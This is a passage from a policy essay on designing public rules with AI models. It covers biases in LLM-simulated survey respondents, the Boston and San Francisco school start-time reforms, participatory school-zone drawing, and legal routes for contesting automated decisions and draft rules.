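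Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same tendency in four models, which inflated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four on surveys of social attitudes and values. Anyone relying on the models to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in at least half of the cases. A ministry that used such a model to find out who would object to a plan could easily consult the wrong people. In Singapore, according to research cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

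The obvious remedies don't work well. Asking the model again helps little, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. When Qi and colleagues added an instruction to represent racial groups fairly, Claude's error for Native American voters rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Consulting several models also adds little. Bang and colleagues found that sixteen models together provided about as much information as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

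Simulated behaviour can also depend on prompt details that should not matter. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that changing the format of the players' descriptions cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. A reviewer should have the designers rerun any such simulation with reworded descriptions. Simulated policy debates also need checking against real events. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) say in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* that researchers rarely do this.

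Language models are more useful as a supplement to a real survey. When Bang and colleagues gave the best model the real overall result for a question, its estimates for particular groups went from being as informative as surveying 27 members of the group to as informative as surveying 163. They still recommend full human samples for single high-stakes questions and for populations with little presence online. Many policy proposals raise high-stakes questions of this kind. Even an accurate survey measures what people think of a rule, which may differ from how they will act under it.

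### How the result moves when the assumptions move

No model of people is exactly right, so the reviewer needs to know which errors would change the decision. For taxes, the critical assumption is often elasticity, or how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. In the AI Economist, a standard regression put elasticity at about 0.87, but the Saez formula gave the best results with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between the workers, which the standard estimate leaves out. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the best tax rate can range from about 20% to 80%, depending on the elasticity assumed.

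The game from Democratic AI is small enough to test by hand. Suppose the players get 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and all put in everything under payment by contribution. The uncertain assumption is how much they would put in under equal shares. The table shows how many coins they have at the end of a round, including those they kept.

| Rule and assumption | Each poorer player | Rich player | Whole group |
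|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by contribution, everyone puts in everything | 6.4 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Equal shares, everyone puts in three quarters | 7.6 | 9.1 | 31.9 |
| Equal shares, everyone puts in a quarter | 5.2 | 9.7 | 25.3 |

Poorer players do better under equal shares if people are fairly generous, and under payment by contribution if people are not. A designer could make either rule look like the obvious choice for the poor by reporting only the assumption that favors it.

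The reviewer can also work out where the ranking changes. If everyone puts in a fraction f of their coins under equal shares, a poorer player ends up with

4(1 − f) + (1.6 × 22f) / 4 = 4 + 4.8f.

This equals 6.4 when f is one half. The reviewer therefore needs only good evidence on whether people would contribute more or less than half, not an exact forecast. Contributions under equal shares fell from round to round, so a short trial could show f above one half when it would later drop below.

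The objective matters here too, because payment by contribution ranks first under both assumptions when results are measured by the group's total. In a real proposal, several assumptions may be wrong at once, so the designers should also vary them together.

### Who loses when the average gains

The table also shows who loses under each choice. When payment by contribution is replaced with equal shares, the rich player loses more than 6 coins under either assumption, even when the poorer players gain. That loss may be justified, but the proposal should state it. For a real policy, the reviewer should ask how many people in each group would lose and how large the biggest losses would be, since a net figure for the group can hide both.

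Voting doesn't remove this problem. Even in the planner's clearest win, about a third of the players voted for equal shares. Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour "the many at the expense of the few". They consider this less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged players are the majority. The risk would be greater for a rule on minority languages or disability access. They suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. They also reject "AI government", in which systems make policy without human intervention. They describe Democratic AI as a research method and say elected representatives should decide whether to use its results.

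### When to run a pilot instead

More modelling is worthwhile as long as it can settle an assumption that affects the decision. If the ranking stays the same under every plausible assumption, the institution can decide without a pilot and monitor the results. If the ranking changes and existing data can't show which assumption is right, the institution should try the rule on a small scale. A trial is most likely to be needed when the rule is unlike anything people have lived under. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that models that imitate past behaviour can do badly outside the conditions they learned from. A more detailed model trained on the same data may have the same fault.

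The council's grant is a good candidate for a pilot. The council could introduce the combined tapers in a few randomly chosen neighbourhoods for a year and compare residents' working hours with those elsewhere. Before starting, it should write down which results would lead it to adopt, change or drop the rule. The pilot needs enough people from each group that might lose out. If 60% of a group would keep their hours, a random sample of 100 members typically gives a figure within about 5 percentage points of that, but a sample of 10 is typically off by about 15.

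Laboratory games are cheaper than pilots and can eliminate bad rules early, as the test against rational players did. But the volunteers in Democratic AI earned at most £8 for less than half an hour, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would respond to a tax on their wages.

Some effects appear only at full scale. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which few people wanted until enough others had one. A staged introduction suits such cases better than a single small pilot, because the institution can extend the rule district by district and stop if the results get worse. People may also act strategically during a trial if they know their actions will shape the final rule, so officials should look for changes in behaviour after the trial ends.

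A pilot can harm the people in it. If a rule could make someone lose their home, the institution should guarantee that participants end up no worse off than under the old rule. This guarantee may change how they behave, which would make the pilot less informative, but the alternative is to discover the harm after the rule applies to everyone.

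## Showing people the effects and the alternatives before the decision

Some plans are hard to pilot. A district can't easily test a new school timetable on a few random families while its buses run on the old one, so people have to judge the plan from what officials show them beforehand. Some of the same researchers worked on new school start times for Boston in 2017 and San Francisco in 2021. Boston withdrew its plan within weeks, while San Francisco implemented its plan.

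### Boston's new start times

School start times affect busing costs because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain that Boston split its schools into three groups in 1990, which started at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years but never did. By 2017, young children in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones, and high school students from disadvantaged families tended to start earlier than their peers.

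The three researchers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a program to find a timetable with later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for younger children, lower bus costs and smaller differences between racial groups. The program did well by those standards, as Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Most families wanted a start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students had one, and it was not the most common slot for any other group. Under the new timetable, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have had one.

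But the plan changed the start times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 people testified against the plan, and five city councillors asked for a delay. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, rescinded the plan within two weeks and left his job six months later, as West (2022) recounts in an editor's letter in *Education Next*. Boston kept the program's bus routes, but according to Goodman it gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

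The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, and had held 17 community meetings. Slides from Boston Public Schools show that most of this consultation was a survey, which reached about 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 students. Respondents could say which start times they liked, but they couldn't object to the timetable because it didn't exist yet. Families saw their own school's new time only in December 2017, the month the school committee approved the reform.

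### Whether a better explanation would have saved the plan

Goodman thinks more explanation might have helped, including pictures of the trade-offs and tools for trying out changes. She quotes Joi Ito of MIT, who doubted that privileged families would volunteer to give up good start times, but believed that people who understood the program's goals would have agreed that the new timetable was "on the whole, better than the previous one". In his column, *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that a staff member at the American Civil Liberties Union asked him to sign an article calling for more democratic use of such algorithms.

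Goodman also thinks it "probably inevitable" that people who lost out would have objected, however well officials explained the change. The two views are compatible, because a parent whose child's start moves from 9:30 to 7:15 can accept everything Ito says about the city as a whole and still sign the petition. A clear account of the goals would probably have had more effect on families who gained from the plan, since they had little reason to come to a meeting to defend a benefit they didn't know about.

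The civil rights groups are harder to fit into either view. Most critics at the main protest came from wealthier areas, but the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and the NAACP, a national organisation that campaigns for the rights of Black Americans, also opposed the plan. They did so although it gave Black and Latino students a much better share of the popular slot, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. A leaflet explaining the plan would not have answered this objection, because the district had counted how many students in each group would start at a good time, but not how rearranging the day would affect a parent on a fixed shift. About 46% of each group would also have started outside the popular slot.

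Showing people the effects of a plan is therefore a way to find out what the objective omits, as well as to win their support. If the district had shown these groups draft timetables in the spring, it could have added a limit on how much any school's timetable could change, or paid for childcare where the change was largest.

No consultation would have satisfied everyone. Bertsimas and colleagues found that parents disagreed about the best start time even within a single school, and that raising the citywide satisfaction score slightly required many more buses. Giving parents more say could also have made the plan less fair. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower survey response rates, so a timetable that closely followed the answers would have favoured families who already had good start times. Goodman similarly argues that families might well have chosen stability, which in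 Boston would have meant less equity.

### San Francisco's faster model

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help. California had passed a law requiring that, by autumn 2022, middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. Before the pandemic, the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times.

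According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the team looked for timetables that were "good enough" instead of the single best one. They replaced the detailed bus model with a much simpler approximation, which cut the time to produce a timetable from the 30 minutes it took in Boston to tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, officials could have seen about 240 timetables in a two-hour meeting, compared with four at the old speed. The team put the results into a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick boxes for the constraints they wanted and see the best remaining options.

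Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that the important gain from the spreadsheet was that officials could work independently of the researchers. When officials have to ask researchers for every variation, each team spends much of its time waiting for the other. The officials also don't know all their requirements at the start. With the spreadsheet, they could add a requirement when they discovered it and look at the results again without calling anyone.

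By April 2021 the district had chosen three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and all 133 schools changed their schedules that year. The new timetable saves more than $5 million a year in transport costs. It also gives many neighbouring elementary schools the same finishing time, so their teachers can train together. Officials are more likely than researchers to think of a requirement like this, which is unrelated to buses.

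### What parents and staff thought a year later

The district surveyed families and staff in spring 2022. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the study's journal, reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. Delarue and colleagues give the survey's size as about 27,000.

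A student poster, *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), gives a more detailed and less positive picture. Patel analysed 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. The average rating was 3.26, where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. The larger figure may be the number of people the district invited, in which case about 23% replied. This would fit the poster's response rates, which ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others.

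| Group | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Parents who got their first choice of start time | 4.09 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their third choice | 1.84 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| White | 3.24 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |

All these parents went through the same process, yet the average differs by more than two points depending on the time their school got. This supports the view that people who lose out object whatever the process. It also suggests that San Francisco's plan survived partly because enough people gained from it. If every respondent had ranked the three times, the averages would imply that between about 39% and 63% of them got their first choice.

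The survey has other limits. SFUSD (2022), the school district, invited only families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools, so it left out high school students, whose sleep was the main reason for the law. In one respect this makes the result more impressive, because elementary schools had to change their start times to free up buses and did not gain the health benefit. Patel found that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute that a school's start moved later, so a school that started half an hour later would score almost a point lower. The poster also reports that satisfaction was slightly lower at schools where more people replied, so unhappy people may have been more likely to answer, and the true average could be a little higher.

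The district ran the survey only after the change, so the results can't show whether opinions improved. The survey also didn't compare people who had used the spreadsheet with people who had not.

### Other reasons why San Francisco's plan survived

The contrast with Boston makes it tempting to credit the spreadsheet, but the two cities differed in at least three other ways.

Opponents in Boston could win by keeping the old timetable, but in San Francisco a California law would soon have made the old timetable illegal for some schools, so the argument was about which new one to adopt. But the law doesn't explain why the change went smoothly or saved money. In CSBA's *Late Start Report 2024* (2024), other districts under the same law report trouble coordinating buses, especially with elementary schools, and a need for extra staff before school.

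The pandemic also helped. San Francisco's schools taught online in 2020–21 and planned to reopen in autumn 2021, so few families had a morning routine that a change would disrupt. Delarue called it a chance to start with "a clean slate".

San Francisco's changes were probably also smaller than Boston's. A later simplified version of the problem includes ten San Francisco schools whose old start times ranged from 8:00 to 9:30. Under the three new times, none of these schools could move by more than 100 minutes, and each had an option within 25 minutes of its old time. In Boston, the move from 9:30 to 7:15 was 135 minutes. San Francisco changed the times of a larger share of its schools, so the size of each change may matter more than how many schools change.

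It is also unclear how much parents used the tool. UVA Darden describes a spreadsheet for policymakers, and the study's abstract also refers to policymakers exploring solutions. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents and principals among the users. Martin worked on both projects, so the later description is first-hand, but the original study is the better source on who explored the solutions. San Francisco is therefore good evidence that officials choose better when they have a fast tool, but weak evidence that parents accept a plan because they could experiment with it.

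Evidence from two cities is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. A district could learn more by sending a random half of its households a personalized account of a draft plan and the other half the usual general announcement, then comparing the two groups' support for the plan and the faults they report.

### Telling each household what will change

Despite this uncertainty, the Boston case shows that families will work out their own losses as soon as they can. It is better for the district to calculate those losses for them while the plan can still change.

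The calculation should cover the household, not just the school. The program assigned times to schools, but Boston parents complained about how those times combined within a family, such as children leaving home up to 90 minutes apart or three different bus schedules. The following invented example assumes a school day of six and a half hours and a parent who gets home at 5:30.

| | Now | Under the plan |
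|---|---|---|
| Younger child's school day | 9:30 to 4:00 | 7:15 to 1:45 |
| Older child's school day | 8:30 to 3:00 | 8:45 to 3:15 |
| Gap between the two starts | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Younger child's wait for the parent | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |

The district can fill in the first three rows from its enrolment records. The last row depends on the parent's job, so the parent has to supply that time, perhaps on a web page or over the phone. The important change for this family is that they would need over two more hours of childcare every day, which nobody could see from a list of start times.

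The notice should also give the reason for the school's new time, the other plans under consideration, the date of the decision, and how to object. It should go to every household in a language the household reads. Meetings and surveys reach only those who attend or reply, and in Boston the families least likely to reply were often those least able to adjust.

Before sending anything, officials can use the same calculation to sort households by the size of the change, read the few hundred worst cases, and check whether these are concentrated in one neighbourhood or income group. Boston published averages for racial groups, which would not show this.

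Personal notices could make a good plan harder to pass, because a family notices the loss of its own two hours more than a small improvement in teenage health across the city. But Boston's families discovered their losses anyway, with nine months left to rearrange their lives, and felt that the district had hidden something. Notices would also have reached the families who stood to gain, and some of them might have spoken up for the plan.

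### Publishing several plans and the price of each concession

If a district publishes only one plan, people who dislike it can only oppose it. With three or four feasible plans, people can say which they prefer and what they would give up for it. One of the plans should be the present arrangement or the smallest change the law allows.

It should also publish the trade-offs of granting each popular request. It can find these by adding the request to the program as a constraint, running the program again and comparing the new best plan with the old one. The comparison has to cover more than money, as a small example shows. Suppose a district has one high school, which needs 40 bus trips, and four elementary schools. Ash and Birch need 30 trips each, and Cedar and Elm need 10 each. A bus can make one trip for each start time, so the busiest start time determines how many buses the district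 needs.

| Request | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The high school must not start at 7:30 | Ash, Cedar | High school | Birch, Elm | 40 |
| Ash must not start at 7:30 either | Birch, Elm | High school | Ash, Cedar | 40 |
| No school may start at 7:30 | None | High school, Cedar, Elm | Ash, Birch | 60 |

The second request adds no buses, so Ash's parents could fairly say it costs the district nothing, but it moves Birch and Elm two hours earlier. The third request spares everyone the early start but needs 20 more buses. Bertsimas and colleagues report that Boston saved almost $5 million by taking 50 buses off the road, or about $100,000 per bus. At that rate, 20 more buses would cost roughly $2 million a year.

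A published list of concessions should therefore state the change in cost and who would have to move. Otherwise a well-organised school can obtain a concession that appears to cost nothing, and the families who have to move because of it find out afterwards. Real bus routes also depend on distance and traffic, so the real figures would be less tidy.

### Letting people change a constraint

No list can include every request, so the district should also let people test their own. Goodman suggests a tool that shows how changing the result for one person or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. She doesn't blame the MIT team for not building one, because Boston didn't ask for it when it set up the competition the team won. A district that buys such a system should require the tool in the contract.

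A public tool has to be fast, so San Francisco used a cruder model of the buses. That is sensible while people are exploring, but a plan that looks affordable in the crude model may not be. Before anyone votes, the district should run the leading plans through a detailed model and publish any differences in the results.

Most parents don't think in terms of constraints and weights, but language models may help translate what they want into those terms. Drossman and colleagues tested this on the ten San Francisco schools, which have 59,049 possible timetables. One language model worked with the optimisation program, while another played 436 stakeholders, such as principals and parents, each with a hidden scoring rule for timetables. The system found a timetable with the highest possible score 17% of the time when the stakeholder could send only one message, 26% when the stakeholder tried to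 state everything relevant in that message, and 65% in a conversation of up to 20 turns.

The stakeholders did better in conversation because they often noticed what mattered to them only after seeing a timetable. For example, one might ask for a later start, then see the resulting timetable and object to the crowding on the buses.

The system's design also affected the results. A general-purpose version that wrote its own code from scratch succeeded in 31% of conversations. The version that reached 65% was given the problem in advance and could do only four things: fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight on a goal, set a limit on a goal, and remove an earlier request. These restrictions kept it from breaking the model unnoticed, as free-form code sometimes did. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1, and the gap between the designs narrowed with newer models.

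Real parents would probably do worse than these results suggest. The simulated stakeholders could check any timetable against their hidden score, whereas a parent has to imagine how a year of mornings would go under it. Stakeholders who spoke in numbers succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 57% for those who spoke vaguely. If real people differ in the same way, a public tool will serve confident and numerate parents best. Staff should sit with people who want help, and the district should check which neighbourhoods the requests come from.

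Each conversation also served only one person. A district can learn from it what one parent would choose, but someone still has to decide between that parent's choice and other parents' choices.

### Drawing San Francisco's school zones with the people involved

San Francisco is trying a fuller version of this approach on a harder problem. In December 2020 its school board approved a policy that will divide the city into zones, each with several elementary schools, and limit families to their own zone when they apply for most school places. The board wanted more diverse schools, shorter journeys and more predictable school assignments, but it did not specify the zone boundaries.

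In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer describe how they have been helping the district draw its zones. People struggled to state their requirements in advance. They noticed some requirements, such as not splitting a zone with a highway or a hill, only when they saw a map that violated them. Other requirements conflicted, and no map could give every zone exactly the same racial mix.

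An earlier version of the paper, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, sets out the steps:

1. Focus groups with parent leaders, district staff and city agencies discussed what to measure. The researchers then built a website where people could draw zones themselves and watch the figures for each zone change.
2. Starting from a feasible map, stakeholders tightened one limit after another until no map could meet them all, and then chose which limit to relax. The researchers repeated this from many directions and ended up with 260 sets of limits.
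3. District staff used a dashboard to narrow the resulting maps down to about 25.

For the second step, the researchers also built a website where people can adjust the limits, or ask a language model to add new ones, and see the resulting map. They had first combined several goals into one weighted score, but people couldn't tell why the program chose one map over another. The final program therefore minimises only the length of the boundaries, which keeps zones compact, and treats everything else as a limit that people can see and change. Other designers could do the same, because it is much easier to argue about "no zone may be short of more than 15% of the seats it needs" than about a weight of 0.3.

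The researchers then simulated where families would apply and which schools they would get. The table gives some of the results.

| | Present system | 59 redrawn attendance areas | 18 zones | 10 zones | 6 zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Students within half a mile of their school | 35.6% | 36% | 36.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% |
| High-poverty schools | 12.4 | 12 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
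| Historically underserved students in those schools | 18.6% | 17.9% | 23.8% | 21% | 14.9% |
| Families getting one of their top three choices | 88.0% | 88.0% | 75.5% | 80.2% | 81.3% |

This table lets anyone see what each option gives up. Six large zones do the most for diversity, but fewer children live within walking distance of their school and fewer families get a school they like. Eighteen small zones bring schools closer but make segregation worse than it is now. The least ambitious option keeps the present system but redraws its 59 attendance areas, and it does at least as well as the current arrangement on every measure in the table. Its gains are small and come from a simulation, but a family that fears losing its choice of schools would want to know about this option.

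The table also lets readers catch mistakes. The text of the earlier version says that a seven-zone map reduces the number of high-poverty schools, but the table's figure for that map is 13.1, higher than the present 12.4. The newer version makes this claim only for six-zone maps.

The process still leaves many choices to officials. One staff member removed maps that looked impractical. The staff then dropped any map outside the top quarter on total score, or outside the top half on any one of diversity, proximity or predictability. This rule would have removed a map that was excellent for diversity but just outside the top half on proximity, even though some residents might have preferred it. The district should publish the maps it removed and its reasons, so that people can challenge how it filtered the maps as well as the ones it kept.

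Nobody knows whether families will accept the outcome, because the district has delayed the zones beyond the 2026–27 school year. The board's approval in 2020 is weak evidence that they will, since Jeloudar and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the boundaries put off the hardest arguments. Boston's school committee also backed its reform unanimously, and the trouble started when parents saw the times for their own schools. To avoid repeating this, San Francisco can send each family its own results under every finalist map before the board chooses one, including the schools it could apply to and its child's likely journey to school.

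## Running a challenge that can change the proposal

Families who know what a plan would do to them can object to it, but an objection improves the plan only if someone has to consider it and can amend the draft. In Boston, protest stopped the timetable but did not lead to a corrected one. A public body that wants a better outcome has to decide in advance who may object, on what grounds, by when and before whom, what help and reply they will get, and whether the plan is put on hold while objections are considered.

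### Challenging a decision and challenging the rule

The council's grant of 600 has a taper that overlaps with the rent supplement. If an official records a resident's income as 21,000 when it is 20,000, the resident can challenge that decision and get the missing money. But if the official has her income right and she is worse off because she worked more, the council has applied the rule correctly, so she has to challenge the rule itself.

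People can bring either kind of challenge alone or together.

| | One person | A group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A resident shows that the council got her income wrong | Two hundred residents show that one software fault got all their incomes wrong |
| Rule | A resident shows that the tapers would leave her worse off for working more | A tenants' association shows that they would do this to everyone in an income range |

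*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes individual from collective challenges, and challenges made in court from those made through other channels. Its interviewees, 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI systems, warned that explanations and appeals don't work if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values these safeguards are meant to serve.

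Robodebt shows the limits of letting people challenge only individual decisions. When a tribunal ruled against income averaging, the ruling settled one person's debt, and the government kept averaging other people's income.

### European rights over individual decisions

The best-known European right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where such a decision rests on the person's consent or is necessary for a contract, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability* that guidance suggests the organisation must review the decision internally, but does not specify how.

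A case from Austria clarified how much explanation people can demand. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, a phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the check. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency must do in practice.

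The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires a credit agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", in the passage quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. Handing over a complicated formula would probably not meet that standard. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that an agency wanting to protect a trade secret must go to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

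The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, this right also applies if a human made the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

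It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out, and the EU did not postpone Article 86 in July. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. An organisation could therefore argue that it owes no explanation before then. For older systems used by public authorities, the wait could last until August 2030.

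Even when these rights apply in full, they mostly don't let people challenge the rule itself. A proposal has not yet decided anyone's case, so there is no decision to contest. If a language model drafts an ordinance and officials apply it by hand, as in Kingsland, neither right would apply after adoption either, because no computer contributes to the individual decisions. A person who wins a challenge gets a new decision, possibly under the same rule. Keller (2022), in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making*, adds that Article 22 serves the needs of the person whose data is at issue and was not designed as a general tool for the public interest.

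The Austrian ruling could still help a collective challenge indirectly. If fifty customers who had been refused compared their explanations, they might find a pattern that none of them could see alone. But this takes time and organisation, and they can do it only after the rule has been applied to them.

### Comment and court review for rules

The US comment procedure lets people object to a federal agency's draft rule without waiting for a decision in their own case. A court can later strike down the adopted rule as arbitrary or on other grounds. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) quotes some of these other grounds from the Administrative Procedure Act, including action beyond the agency's legal authority and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

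None of these grounds lets a judge replace a lawful rule with a better one, so someone who thinks the agency chose the wrong objective or overlooked a better plan has the best chance at the comment stage. Filing the objection with evidence is worthwhile even if the agency seems certain to refuse, because the agency must give reasons, and a weak reply to a strong objection may help a later court case.

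Going to court over a rule is expensive. Keller explains that organisations look for one case with visible harm and a likely win, and often need crowdfunding to bring it. Courts also tend to focus on harm to particular individuals, which makes it hard to challenge a rule that harms many people slightly. Outside funding can help, but the funder may take a share of the compensation, as in the Robodebt settlement.

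### Grounds for objecting

A body that runs its own procedure can accept more kinds of objection than a court does. These five kinds cover most objections people might raise to a draft rule.

| Ground | What the objector should show | What should follow if they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | An error in the data, the forecast or the text | Correct it and run the tests again |
| Wrong objective | Something important that the goal leaves out or undervalues | Elected officials reconsider the goal and publish how the plans rank under the new one |
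| Unfair burden | A loss that falls heavily on an identifiable group | Limit the loss, share it or compensate for it |
| Unlawful | A conflict with a higher law or a missed procedural step | Stop until the conflict is resolved |
| Better alternative | A different rule that meets the same goals at a lower cost or with smaller losses | Test it in the same way and publish the comparison |

A shorter list of permitted objections is easier to manage, because officials can deal with factual errors quickly, whereas arguments about objectives may never end. But if people can object only to factual errors, they can't challenge the objective, even if a programmer chose it. The list is too short if officials keep rejecting objections as out of scope.

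Many organisations want broader grounds for challenge. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including an efficient way to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". It published 116 responses to the proposal, and Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies. Respondents suggested also allowing challenges to a system's design, its training data, its decision rules and its effects on whole groups. Several pointed out that individuals would struggle to challenge a system's design because they can't see how it works. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect than of what affected people need.

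### Who may object, by when and before whom

Letting only affected people object keeps out campaigners with no stake in the plan, but also people who don't yet know it will affect them, such as families who will move to the district next year. The Victorian Information Commissioner's office suggested to the Australian government that people who might be affected in future should be able to object. Other respondents wanted class actions and the right to act on someone else's behalf.

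It is better to let anyone object to a draft rule, because an error in the text is an error no matter who finds it. Objectors should have to prove a personal stake only when they claim a personal loss. An open procedure can still fail if most objections come from the neighbourhoods that lose least, which may happen if only well-organised residents hear about the procedure.

Objections need a deadline because the body has to vote at some point. Landau and colleagues want governments to notify the public before adopting an automated system, so that people can challenge the whole system before it harms many people. Six weeks seems reasonable for a local rule if counted from the day each household receives its own results. Since some effects appear only in practice, the body should also accept objections during the rule's first year. If many objections arrive just after the deadline, people probably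 found out about the effects too late.

Objections can go to the body that wrote the proposal or to an independent reviewer. Internal review is quick, and the reviewers can change the draft, but they may be defending their own work. Tribunals and courts are more independent, but respondents in Australia pointed to the cost of court cases and the pressure on legal aid. For public decisions, the Law Council of Australia proposed internal review first, then an independent regulator, then a court.

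That order also suits rules, as long as the internal reviewer did not help write the draft and can propose amendments directly to the people who vote on it. Internal review is failing if it almost never changes anything while outside reviewers often do. Outside review is failing if the government loses case after case but keeps the rule, as happened with Robodebt.

### Help, replies and suspension

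Leaving people to object without help favours those with time and education, although it is cheap and formally treats everyone alike. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Seven knew little about AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot. Each read an invented letter from their own city, which used AI to help detect illegal holiday rentals. The letter warned of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

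The interviewees wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision, get support from the city and from other people in the same position, and know who was responsible. None of them had actually received such a letter, and the study concerns a single decision, so it can't show how people would behave when challenging a rule. But 14 of the 21 had a background in computing, engineering, law or business, and people without such training probably need at least as much help.

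The letter also shows how wording can narrow a challenge. It offered owners a chance to explain "this violation", which assumes the city was right. A notice about a draft rule should instead list the grounds for objecting, with an example of each. It should also name a free adviser who doesn't work for the team that wrote the draft. If many people contact the adviser but few file an objection, the procedure is probably too hard to use.

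Officials can answer every objection separately or write one reply for each distinct point. Separate replies reassure people that somebody read what they wrote, but when there are thousands of objections, they tend to turn into stock paragraphs. One published reply for each point is easier to check. In it, officials should state whether they accept the facts in the objection, what they will change, and their reasons for anything they reject. Each objector should get a link or a letter identifying the reply that covers their point. A reply fails if it restates the plan's goals without mentioning the objector's evidence.

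Landau and colleagues suggest treating a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of flaws in the system. This is sensible, but a low rate is not evidence that the rule is good, because people may not know they can object. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey about content moderation in which 230 of 519 social media users had appealed. Many of them had received no instructions or no response.

Before adoption, the vote should wait until the replies are public. Once a rule is in force, it is harder to decide whether to suspend it during a review. Automatic suspension prevents harm in the meantime, but it lets any objector hold up a benefit that other people need. Without suspension, the body may spend years repaying money it should never have taken. A reviewer can compare the harm of suspending the rule with the harm of keeping it if the objection turns out to be right, and suspend only the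 disputed part. For example, a council should stop collecting disputed debts at once, but it can keep paying a grant while people argue about the taper. Frequent refunds suggest that the reviewer suspends rules too rarely. If people often drop their objections as soon as they win a delay, the reviewer may be suspending rules too often.

### Whether the public is owed a justification of the whole system

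These procedures work better if people know what the body was trying to achieve. The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that the public is owed what she calls a system-level justification. She lists five things that officials could justify:

1. the result in one person's case
2. the decision rule
3. the choice of what to optimise
4. how the system was trained, and how well it does the job
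5. the effects on different groups and on relations between them.

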